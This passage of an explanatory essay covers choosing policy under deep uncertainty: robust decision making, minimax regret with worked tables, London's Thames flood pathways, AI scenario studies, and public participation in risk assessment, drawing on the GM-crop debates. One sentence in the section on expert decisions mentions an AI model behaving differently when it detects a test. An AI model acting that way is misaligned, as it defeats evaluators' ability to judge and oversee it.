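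## How can a policy be chosen without agreeing on a forecast?

Whether a staged release leaves enough time to correct mistakes depends on how fast AI improves and how soon harms appear, and informed people disagree about both. Under such deep uncertainty, a government can still compare policies and look for a robust one, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

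### Robust Decision Making

Ordinary decision analysis starts with a forecast. The analyst gives each future a probability and recommends the policy with the best average result. Around the turn of the millennium, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. With this method, the analyst starts with the policies and searches for futures in which they would fail. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that analysts use computers to stress-test strategies, not to make better predictions.

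Two Oxford philosophers, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with an early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert:

1. List the candidate policies. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two.
2. Build a model that calculates the results of each policy. They simulated a varied population of energy users whose decisions affected the economy, which in turn affected their later decisions.
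3. Run the policies through many plausible futures. Some inputs were well known, but for others there was only a plausible range. The possible combinations were far too numerous to try, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent the rest.
4. Find where each policy fails. Robalino and Lempert compared each policy with the best one available in the same future, and varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.
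5. Revise. The analyst searches the full range of futures for cases that contradict the result, uses them to design better policies, and repeats the analysis.

The combination could do better than a tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technologies brought increasing returns as production grew or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with these features. The combination was preferable whenever both probabilities were moderate or large, so two officials could disagree about whether the probabilities were moderate or large and still choose the same policy.

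A map like this is the method's most useful product because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. But all 1,611 futures came from one model, so a fault in that model could distort all of them.

### Three policies and three futures

In an invented example, a government must choose between light rules for AI developers, rules that tighten in stages, and an early pause in development. The table gives the loss under each policy in three possible futures.

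| | Slow progress | Fast but manageable | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light rules** | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| **Staged rules** | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| **Early pause** | 35 | 30 | 20 |

Three forecasters give different probabilities for these futures. Under the first forecast, for example, the expected loss from light rules is 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.6.

| Probabilities (slow, manageable, dangerous) | Light rules | Staged rules | Early pause |
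|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | **3.6** | 10.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 18 | **13** | 31.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 82 | 34 | **22.5** |

Each forecast favours a different policy. The philosopher John Broome would advise the government to make its own best estimate of the probabilities and minimize the expected loss. But Mogensen and Thorstad explain that the best policy on one estimate may be disastrous on another that the evidence does not rule out. A government that trusts the first forecaster expects to lose 3.6 under light rules, but if the third forecaster is right, the expected loss under the same rules is 82.

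The minimax regret rule needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have brought. In the dangerous future, the pause has the smallest loss, 20, so the regret of light rules is 100 − 20 = 80.

| | Slow progress | Fast but manageable | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light rules** | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
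| **Staged rules** | 10 | 0 | 20 | **20** |
| **Early pause** | 35 | 20 | 0 | 35 |

The government then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In this example, that policy is staged rules, which are best in only one future but come within 20 of the best policy in every future.

Forecasters who disagree about the odds may also support the same policy. If they all ruled out the manageable future, light rules would have the lowest expected loss when the chance of the dangerous future was below about 14%. Staged rules would be best between about 14% and 56%, and the pause would be best above that. Forecasters who put the chance at 20% and 50% could both support staged rules.

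### How an unused option can change the choice

Suppose someone adds a fourth policy, a permanent ban, with losses of 100, 100 and 0. The ban lowers the smallest possible loss in the dangerous future from 20 to 0, which adds 20 to the regret of every other policy in that future.

| | Slow progress | Fast but manageable | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light rules** | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
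| **Staged rules** | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Early pause** | 35 | 20 | 20 | **35** |
| **Permanent ban** | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 |

Adding the ban switches the choice from staged rules to the pause, even though nobody has learned anything new about either policy and the ban ties for last. A group that wanted a pause could therefore get one by insisting that the government consider a ban.

Lempert and two colleagues defended using regret to compare policies in 2003, arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. This argument has some merit. In the dangerous future, an official who had chosen staged rules would have more to explain if a ban had also been an option.

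Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that irrelevant options should not affect the choice. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and people then discovered that it had already been unavoidable, the outcome would be a catastrophe, but the regret would be zero because no policy would have done better.

### Good enough in most futures

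Many analysts of deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy whose results are good enough across the widest range of possibilities. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as low regret, which compares a policy with the other available options, so adding an option can change which policy is chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit on losses. If the government accepts losses of up to 35, only the early pause is acceptable in all three futures, and adding the ban as an option doesn't change that.

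They support this with an analogy to an election in which each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy for cutting emissions, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the combination is then offered in two versions, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. In approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combination can vote for both versions. Protection against this kind of split is valuable because officials can divide almost any policy into versions.

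A fixed limit brings its own difficulty, because the result depends on where the government sets it. In the example with three policies:

| Largest acceptable loss | Light rules | Staged rules | Early pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 future | **2 futures** | 0 futures |
| 35 | 2 futures | 2 futures | **3 futures** |
| 40 | 2 futures | **3 futures** | **3 futures** |

Counting passes and failures also ignores how bad a failure is. With a limit of 35, a loss of 40 under staged rules counts the same as a loss of 100 under light rules.

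Mogensen and Thorstad's deeper worry is that robust satisficing depends on hidden probabilities. To say that a policy works in "most" futures, an analyst has to decide how much each future counts. Counting them equally has the same effect as treating them as equally likely. In 1972, three operations researchers who proposed an influential measure of robustness acknowledged that it was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities.

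Suppose a policy passes in a given future if its loss there is no more than 20. Light rules and staged rules each pass in two of the three futures, and the pause passes in one. An analyst then divides the dangerous future into three, in which criminals misuse AI, developers lose control of it, or countries go to war over it. If the losses are the same in all three, the pause now passes in three of the five futures and the others still pass in two, so the pause wins because the analyst described the danger in more detail.

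Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. If analysts count sets of probabilities instead of futures, they can say that the evidence does not single out any set as correct, so giving the sets weights is not a bet on which one is true. But analysts more commonly count futures, and the answer does not help there because exactly one future will happen.

Dividing a future in this way does not affect minimax regret, because three identical futures have the same largest regret as one. But minimax regret is very sensitive to extreme futures. If someone adds a future with losses of 1,000 under light rules, 500 under staged rules and 100 under the pause, the pause wins, however far-fetched that future is. In the discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an advocate of these methods concedes that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary. The advocate thinks that judgement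 and techniques for finding relevant scenarios help, and that "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" would be counter-productive. But leaving out a future as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, which brings back part of the dispute about probabilities.

There is also no record of long-term success. The policies play out over decades, and studies so far have examined how people use the tools and what they think of them. Mogensen and Thorstad do not reach a firm conclusion about robust satisficing, and they suspect that another way of combining the "votes" may be better still.

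Most of these objections apply to using the method to choose a single best policy. Lempert and his colleagues usually make the weaker claim that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, which decision-makers must then weigh. It is useful for a minister to know that staged rules are best when the chance of danger is between 14% and 56%, provided the losses in the table are roughly right.

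### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

A government can plan to change its policy as conditions change. With adaptive pathways, planners set out several possible sequences of measures and decide in advance which signposts, such as a measured rise in sea level, will trigger a change. One of the best-known examples is London's flood plan, which England's Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012.

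The defences along the Thames Estuary protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). They include the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates in east London that close when a high tide would flow over the river walls upstream. As the sea rises, the gates must close more often. Each closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency set a limit averaging 50 closures a year. Raising the walls upstream allows the gates to stay open on more tides, and the agency has to do this before closures reach the limit.

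Planners monitor ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. They review the evidence every five years and update the plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. If the sea rises faster than expected, they can bring a deadline forward or switch to another set of measures. The planned heights of the walls stay the same.

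The first full review found that sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990. Rivers also seemed to be carrying more water, but their flow varies so much naturally that the agency could not tell whether the increase would last.

The agency and the University of Southampton then built a simulation of future closures that accounted for sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and possible improvements in forecasting. Brand and Haigh report in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the results led the agency to make the deadline for raising the upstream walls 15 years earlier. The table compares the original plan with the 2023 update, using the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

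| Step | Original deadline | Deadline after the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also stopped favouring two of the options for the barrier, because the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together. It kept every option open and will reassess them by 2030.

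This is good evidence that monitoring can change a major decision decades before a deadline, but weaker evidence that adaptive pathways protect people better than an ordinary plan would. An ordinary plan can also include regular reviews, and there is no identical city with an ordinary plan to compare London with. The agency had promised the update for 2022 but published it in April 2023.

The new dates may already be too late. According to a *Financial Times* report from August 2026, relayed in Russian in 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, the barrier will need replacing between 2050 and 2060, and closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due. The barrier also closed 50 times in 2013–14, but one bad season is weak evidence of a trend, which is one reason to use an average as the signpost.

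A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the harm occurs. On the Thames, planning an upgrade to the downstream defences takes 10 to 15 years, but the sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it. AI companies' if-then commitments, which are promises to add safeguards once a model shows a certain ability, are also a kind of signpost, but they may give much less warning. If a dangerous ability spreads within six months of its discovery and a new law takes two years to pass, the signpost will help only a government that already has the power to act.

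### Completed scenario studies for AI

Several governments have commissioned studies that consider how AI might develop without choosing one forecast. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published one in February 2026, titled *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In it, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not rule out AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so a plateau would now begin at a higher level than the one in the OECD's stalled scenario.

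Britain's Government Office for Science described five possible futures in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". One of the main findings, published in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". Even if progress slowed sharply, companies could still get more out of AI by finding new ways to build it into products.

The difference could affect policy. A government that spends heavily to prepare for mass job losses could use the OECD's stalled scenario to test whether that money might be wasted. The British set would provide a weaker test. Both sets of experts considered the same technology in the same period, so a government would be wise to test its plans against both.

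These scenarios could form the columns of a table like the one above. Hobbs and colleagues present theirs as a baseline for analysing future developments and their effects. To complete the table, analysts would have to choose policies and estimate each policy's loss in each future, and those estimates may be as disputed as the probabilities.

### Proposals for AI

Other publications recommend ways to govern AI under deep uncertainty but do not test them. The broadest, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025), is a RAND paper about the rapid growth of human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert argues that when experts are sure to be surprised, relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. He recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and involving the public in the analysis. His argument is a reason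 to try the method on AI, though the paper covers much more than AI.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies research on complex systems to AI. Complex systems, such as financial markets, have many parts that interact in ways that are hard to predict. For example, a program that predicts house prices may influence buyers, whose purchases then influence its next predictions. A defect in one widely used AI model can spread to every product that companies build on it.

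Kolt and colleagues recommend that governments prepare to act early and on a large scale, revise their rules as information arrives, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. Border closures do most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least, so the case for intervention does not always grow stronger as evidence accumulates, even though people often expect it to. They think the same may be true of AI harms that spread quickly. The analogy works best for harms that a government could still contain at that early stage.

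They also examined four prominent sets of rules for AI and found that all four could be changed, but none specified what information should prompt a change. They say this is not necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. That is a fair reason to let regulators decide how to respond, but a less persuasive reason to have no signposts at all. Rules that are easy to revise can change in response to elections as readily as to evidence. One of the four, President Biden's executive order on AI, was easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Planners on the Thames fixed the limit on closures in advance but left open how to replace the barrier. AI regulators could likewise combine firm signposts with flexible responses.

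*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for public bodies that is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Each body would track what AI can do and agree in advance which abilities or patterns of incidents will trigger stricter controls, such as independent review or suspension. It would also review its arrangements every three or six months, far more often than the Thames planners do. Xavier says nobody has tested the framework.

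In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock look for policies that make sense under extreme uncertainty about what AI will be able to do and what harm or benefit it will bring. They accept that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but reject the idea that governments must always trade one against the other.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, is the proposal closest to Robust Decision Making. It calls for software that generates tens of thousands of futures, so that research organizations can find out where their AI policies fail. One set of futures might begin with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where factories make many of the most advanced chips. The results would depend on whether the factories survived, how many chips the United States had stored and whether the Dutch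 government restricted exports of chipmaking machines. The author knew of nobody doing this kind of modeling for AI governance.

The post compares the method to preparing for the board game Othello. A player who plans for one likely sequence of moves is unprepared when the opponent does something else. It is better to test general strategies in billions of simulated games, find the positions where the best one fails, and prepare for those. Othello has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. The main obstacle to using the method for AI governance is that nobody knows how governments, companies and AI systems will respond to one another, so modellers would have to invent many of the rules. The author sees "no major hurdles" to applying a tested method in a new field, which seems too optimistic.

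The post is more cautious about signposts. A good signpost must rarely miss a real danger, rarely give a false alarm, and appear early enough for people to respond. When companies and governments keep their progress secret, people may not see the signpost until they already need to act. Organizations would then have to make expensive preparations for many events that never happen.

Its author also warns that if several organizations adapt the same basic model, they may all make the same mistake. Separate teams could reduce that danger by building models with different assumptions. A policy that did well in all of them would deserve more trust than one that did well in thousands of runs of a single model.

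## Who should decide which risks count?

Before analysts can test AI policies against many futures, someone has to decide which losses to count. An analyst who counts deaths but not lost jobs has taken a position on what the policy is for. Scholars of science and technology argue that every risk assessment involves such choices, even in the parts that look purely technical, and that experts should not make them alone.

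### Value choices in a risk assessment

In 2003, British researchers published the first results of large field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops that tolerate weedkiller. GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have used conventionally bred crops that also tolerate weedkiller as the comparison, which would show the effect of the genetic modification. But someone worried about wildlife might care more about what happens when farmers switch from the crops they grow now to GM ones.

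Stirling and Mayer (2004), in *GM crops: good or bad?*, an article in *EMBO Reports*, consider this a legitimate dispute that science alone cannot settle. Sue Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a group that raised concerns about genetic modification. She and Stirling describe choices of this kind throughout a risk assessment:

- **What counts as harm?** European regulators used to assess mainly the GM plant itself. Under a law revised in 2001, they also consider how farmers change their methods to suit it.
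- **Whose harm?** A crop that is safe to eat may still hurt farmers who have to buy new seed every year.
- **Compared with what?** The British trials would have answered a different question if the researchers had planted different crops alongside the GM ones.
- **How safe is safe enough?** Extra allergy tests may seem a needless delay to someone who expects great benefits from a crop, and ordinary care to someone who expects few.

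A committee's conclusion may also depend on which experts sit on it. Molecular biologists, for example, tend to be more confident than ecologists that they can predict a GM crop's dangers from its genes.

On the traditional view, scientists measure a risk and politicians then decide how much of it to accept. Stirling and Mayer reply that measuring a risk also involves value choices. They are right about comparisons, since researchers must choose what to compare a GM crop with before they plant anything. But that choice does not make the results a matter of opinion. An opponent of GM crops still has to accept that the GM maize in these trials was better for wildlife than the conventional maize.

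### Who should check the experts?

If experts cannot avoid value choices, more people could examine their work. The philosophers of science Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) proposed this in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*. They sort problems by how uncertain the system is and how much is at stake. When both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. When either is moderate, the decision also needs professional judgement, such as a surgeon's. When either is high, they recommend "post-normal science", in which everyone with a stake in the decision helps check the evidence. In a later guide, Funtowicz gives sea-level rise and the Covid-19 pandemic as examples.

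Funtowicz and Ravetz call this wider group of reviewers an extended peer community. Its members can contribute local knowledge and informal surveys. A farmer, for example, may know that growers ignore a spraying rule that official assessors assume they follow. Local people have interests and biases, but Funtowicz points out that specialists do too, and that they often lack practical knowledge.

He and Ravetz also designed a notation, NUSAP, that shows how far a number can be trusted. It gives the numeral, the unit, the spread, an assessment of reliability and the "pedigree", or how people produced the number. For the survey of AI researchers described earlier, the numeral would be 5 and the unit would be the percentage chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit. The spread would be 0% to 70%, and the assessment would be "unreliable". The pedigree would be personal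 judgements, collected in a survey that about 15% of those invited answered. An official who saw all five entries would be less likely to mistake the 5% for a measurement.

A reader of Funtowicz's guide objected that people would also fight over how uncertain the science is. Supporters of a policy say the science is certain enough to act on, and opponents say it is not. Funtowicz and Ravetz also overstate their case when they call traditional methods ineffective whenever the stakes are high. The stakes at the Large Hadron Collider were extremely high, yet ordinary physics produced a good safety case, and the critics whose objections improved it were also physicists.

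Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, thinks wider review is not enough if the reviewers must accept the experts' framework. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris". She argues that these methods encourage too much confidence in what they include and exclude people who can't argue in technical terms. Experts who use them also learn only the lessons that fit the methods' assumptions. For example, toxicologists have refined their tests of single chemicals, although people are exposed to many at once. After a gas leak at a US-designed factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but it developed no new way to assess the danger of moving a technology into a very different industrial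 culture.

Jasanoff wants to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility", habits of thought that start from the limits of prediction. She organizes them around four questions.

| Focus | Question | What a conventional assessment may miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | What is the purpose? | Whether analysts have defined the problem too narrowly |
| **Vulnerability** | Who will be hurt? | How history, place and social ties affect people's ability to cope |
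| **Distribution** | Who benefits? | How a technology changes incomes and power, which an ethics committee may consider only at the end |
| **Learning** | How can we know? | That people with little power may explain a failure differently from those in charge |

When the answers to these questions conflict, an official still has to decide what to do. A new technology may benefit most people and seriously hurt a few, and knowing who those few are does not settle whether to allow it. But a decision would be hard to justify to the people it hurts if nobody had asked these questions first.

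### Asking before the technology is finished

The political scientist David Guston wanted these discussions to start in the laboratory. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the term as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Anticipatory governance responds to the Collingridge dilemma without relying on a single correct forecast.

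At his nanotechnology centre at Arizona State University, Guston combined foresight, which meant working out several plausible futures; integration, which brought social scientists and humanities scholars together with the scientists; and engagement, which involved members of the public in discussions. Critics objected that nanotechnology was too vague a subject to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who worked so closely with scientists would come to share their overconfidence. Guston accepts that the approach may not be a complete solution. It also depends on imagination, so a society still needs institutions that can respond quickly to events outside the scenarios.

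Responsible innovation adds an explicit demand that researchers be willing to change course. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, developed it partly through one of the first major research projects on geoengineering, which Britain's research councils funded. It has four dimensions, which are easiest to understand for a project of that kind:

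- **Anticipation:** The researchers ask where the work might lead, including whether a small experiment could make large-scale cooling of the planet more likely.
- **Reflexivity:** They examine their own assumptions and motives, such as the belief that a technical remedy is needed at all.
- **Inclusion:** They involve people outside the project, who may have different worries.
- **Responsiveness:** They change the project, or stop it, because of what they learn.

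Without responsiveness, the other three can produce reports that nobody acts on. A public funder can insist on responsiveness by withholding money, but a private company under commercial pressure has less reason to stop. Jasanoff had already complained that reforms left the public out of companies' decisions about product design.

Andrew Maynard, who directs the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University, tries to give companies a motive of their own. Maynard (2023), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, defines a risk as a threat to something people value, now or in the future, which can include trust, privacy or control over one's own life as well as health or money. He focuses on "orphan risks", which organizations overlook because nobody is clearly responsible for them and there are no agreed tools or standards for dealing with them. He lists 18, including loss of agency, effects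 on later generations, geopolitics, and criminals or others who use a technology for their own ends.

His lab's planning sheet turns this into a routine. A company writes down three things that matter to each of four groups (the company itself, its investors, its customers and the community) and picks two or three of the twelve to focus on. It marks the orphan risks that threaten them, chooses a few actions that each take two to four weeks, and reviews the results every quarter. Maynard's worked example is a hypothetical AI company controlled by a non-profit. Its investors want financial returns, and the community wants fair access to the technology.

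Filling in the sheet could reveal a danger that nobody in the company had been responsible for. But the company answers on the community's behalf, and the sheet has no obvious place for people who would rather the company didn't build the product. The suggested actions, such as reading a book or talking to a customer, are also very small compared with a possible catastrophe. A summary of a 2018 talk by Maynard, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, describes risk innovation as "more a mindset than a methodology". That makes it hard to test whether companies that adopt risk innovation avoid more harm.

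### Mapping a disagreement about GM crops

A method called multicriteria mapping shows where people disagree and how much the disagreement matters. In the late 1990s, during a bitter public argument over GM food in Britain, the food company Unilever paid for a trial of the method. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) reports the results. For the trial, Stirling and Mayer interviewed twelve leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental groups about ways of growing oilseed rape.

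1. Each participant considered six options: organic farming, farming with reduced use of pesticides, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different systems of regulation. Participants could add others, and between them they added 18.
2. Participants chose their own criteria for judging the options. The total came to 117.
3. They scored every option on each criterion twice, once on optimistic assumptions and once on pessimistic ones, and explained why.
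4. They gave each criterion a weight to show how much it mattered.
5. A computer multiplied scores by weights and added them up, giving a range for each option. Participants saw the results and could revise their answers.

An invented example with two options and two criteria shows how this works. Adviser A gives wildlife 70% of the weight and yield 30%, and adviser B does the reverse. Both accept the same scores, from 0 to 100. Organic farming's pessimistic scores are 70 for wildlife and 30 for yield, so A's pessimistic result for it is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58.

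| | Wildlife score | Yield score | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organic farming** | 70–90 | 30–50 | 58–78 | 42–62 |
| **GM crop** | 30–60 | 70–90 | 42–69 | 58–81 |

A prefers organic farming and B prefers the GM crop, although they agree on every fact. But the ranges for the two options overlap, so each must admit that the other option could turn out better.

In the real study, weights explained only part of the disagreement. Participants differed more over which issues to include, how to define them and how to measure an option's performance. Every participant, including those from industry and government, listed at least some concerns that fell outside existing regulation.

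The maps also showed some agreement that had not been apparent in the public argument. Participants with a wide range of views rated organic farming highly on environmental criteria, and it usually did well overall. One participant from the biotechnology industry rated it as highly as any GM option. One opponent of GM crops accepted that some of them, at their best, might perform as well as some conventional alternatives at their worst. People on all sides saw value in pursuing several kinds of farming at once, in case any one failed.

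The twelve participants could not represent a country, and none was an ordinary member of the public. A different twelve might have been less favourable to organic farming. Adding up the scores also assumes that enough of one benefit can make up for a loss elsewhere. Someone who believes that altering genes is wrong in principle cannot express this as a weight, although the interviews let participants rule out an option and explain why.

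### Advice that reports disagreement

Stirling thinks science advisers should give "plural and conditional" advice that sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and states the assumptions and values on which each depends. Committees usually spend hours negotiating a single conclusion. In his experience of setting standards for toxic substances, recording the different views and the reasons for them would often have been more accurate, and perhaps quicker.

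The usual objection to presenting alternatives is that ministers need an answer. Civil servants told Stirling that the GM crop maps would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, welcomed having the alternatives laid out when he presented the results to her. One minister's reaction is some evidence that officials underestimate what politicians can handle, though it does not show that the advice led to a better decision.

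Stirling's best example of plural advice is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' conflicting recommendations and reasons but still sets a rate. However, the government gives those members a shared inflation target. Advisers on a new technology may also disagree about the goal, so a vote among them would settle less.

Britain came closer to Stirling's proposal in 2003, with an official scientific review of GM crops that openly discussed gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion. Stirling served on the review panel and found that supporters and critics worked together more easily because neither side had to win. But the panel's minutes record covert attempts to damage his career, and by 2010 Britain had not held another review of this kind.

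Reporting disagreement could also help companies that want to create doubt, as tobacco companies did. If advisers have to give the reasons and assumptions behind each view, readers can see which views have little support. Someone must still decide which interpretations are reasonable enough to include, and that decision can be political. Stirling thinks a single definitive answer is more vulnerable to political manipulation because it hides the choices behind it, though he does not claim to remove politics from advice.

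### Does public involvement change decisions?

So far, most of the people scoring options and writing advice have been specialists. Many European governments have also invited ordinary citizens to discuss farm biotechnology. Levidow (2022) found that these exercises helped hold governments to account for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the choice to develop them. The organizers generally assumed that the technology was progress, and steered deeper objections into questions about regulation. Some participants resisted these limits.

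European law changed in a similar way. The public outcry of the late 1990s helped bring about the 2001 revision, which broadened what regulators had to examine but did not require anyone to ask whether Europe should pursue GM crops or improve farming in some other way.

Campaigners have sometimes had more effect on a product than official exercises. In 1998, an American seed company patented a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers could not save seed to plant the next year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, a small organization, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique the "Terminator" and led a worldwide campaign against it. Monsanto backed down while the technology was still years from the market. Jasanoff reads this as the public assessing a technology for itself because official processes had failed to. Such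 campaigns can influence a technology early, but they favour people who are skilled with the media, and the campaigners are not elected.

Openness can also make a dispute worse. Jasanoff describes a 1998 US law that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. The senator who proposed it wanted to force Harvard researchers to release the data behind a study that supported strict limits on air pollution. People with a stake in a decision may use such access to attack a study, with no interest in reaching a better judgement together.

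Ordinary people can take part in quite technical assessments if they have enough time and help. In the London borough of Camden, researchers recruited four panels of twelve people with no knowledge of the subject to consider the shortage of kidneys for transplant. The panels used multicriteria mapping, and specialists did the same separately. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, some policies ranked clearly above others despite wide disagreement.

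In 2012, researchers at the University of East Anglia used citizens' panels and interviews with specialists to compare geoengineering with other responses to climate change. Participants consistently rated geoengineering below measures that cut emissions, such as renewable energy. Narrower studies had given a very different impression, which supports Stirling and Mayer's point about choosing which options to compare.

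These results show that lay people can compare options and explain their preferences, but not whether a panel could spot an error in a technical claim, since the panel's members learned most of the facts from the organizers' material and specialists. People with direct experience, such as patients or farmers, may be better able to challenge those facts. A random sample is better for finding out what the wider public would accept.

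Good exercises are also slow. STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* describes a process that lasted a year and a half, in which each citizens' group met six times and attended a joint workshop. A company that releases an AI model every two months would release nine in that time. The delay is a particular problem for post-normal science, which Funtowicz recommends for urgent decisions even though it relies on dialogue among a growing number of people. A standing panel could meet at short notice. Governments could also ask panels about matters that change more slowly than the models, such as how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept and in return for what.

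### Who decides which AI risks count?

In a December 2023 talk, reported in ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, Maynard complained that computer scientists had played an outsized role in developing AI without adequately understanding its consequences for society. People have usually had time to invent solutions to the problems that new technologies caused, but he fears that AI's consequences may arrive before people can find solutions. He also warned that what policymakers call "responsible AI" differs from responsible innovation.

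Attempts to quantify AI risk have neglected common-cause failures, which gives Maynard's complaint some support, although researchers have begun to borrow methods from engineering. But expertise in risk would not settle the value choices either. Maynard told his audience that people can steer transformative AI but cannot stop it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reject that assumption. The organizers of the biotechnology exercises made a similar assumption when they treated GM crops as progress.

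Laws that sort AI systems by risk contain value choices too. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" ones and regulates most others lightly or not at all. For instance, it bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or school but allows it for medical or safety reasons, a distinction that no measurement could settle. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that any such system has to define who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and that the answers tend to favour groups whose interests already count. Fry adds that for some AI systems nobody can calculate the likelihood or the size of the harm, so the word "risk" suggests more knowledge than regulators have.

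A defender of the Act can answer that elected politicians debated its categories in public, which is how a democracy is supposed to make value choices. This answer is good for the list of bans but weaker for high-risk systems, because the Act requires their developers to identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies therefore make many of the detailed judgements about what counts as a serious risk to other people's rights.

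The case for leaving more of these decisions to technical experts is strongest when a hazard is new. It took specialists to realize that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system, and a citizens' panel could not discover that an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test. Funtowicz and Jasanoff would accept this, since both want to supplement expert analysis rather than replace it. The practical question is which decisions need technical knowledge, since some reach technical experts first without requiring it.

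Choosing what to compare a new AI model with often doesn't require specialist knowledge. Suppose that each new model makes a criminal 5% more likely to succeed than the best model already available does. If developers compare each model only with the previous best, each can report a small added risk. But after ten releases, the criminal's chance of success will have risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Specialists have to measure the 5%, but members of the public can understand the difference between comparing a model with last month's and comparing it with a world without such models. They could choose the baseline once, before the first release.

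## Do the lessons of recombinant DNA and nanotechnology carry over to AI?

People who write about AI often return to two earlier cases in which scientists and the public argued about who should decide which risks of a new technology count. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In the 2000s, governments paid for research on the dangers of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, while the field was still young. Both were attempts to manage a technology before it had caused a known disaster.

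### The pause of 1974

In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA. A possible next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists for their views and postponed that step, as Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson had issued the US rules on this research as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of it.

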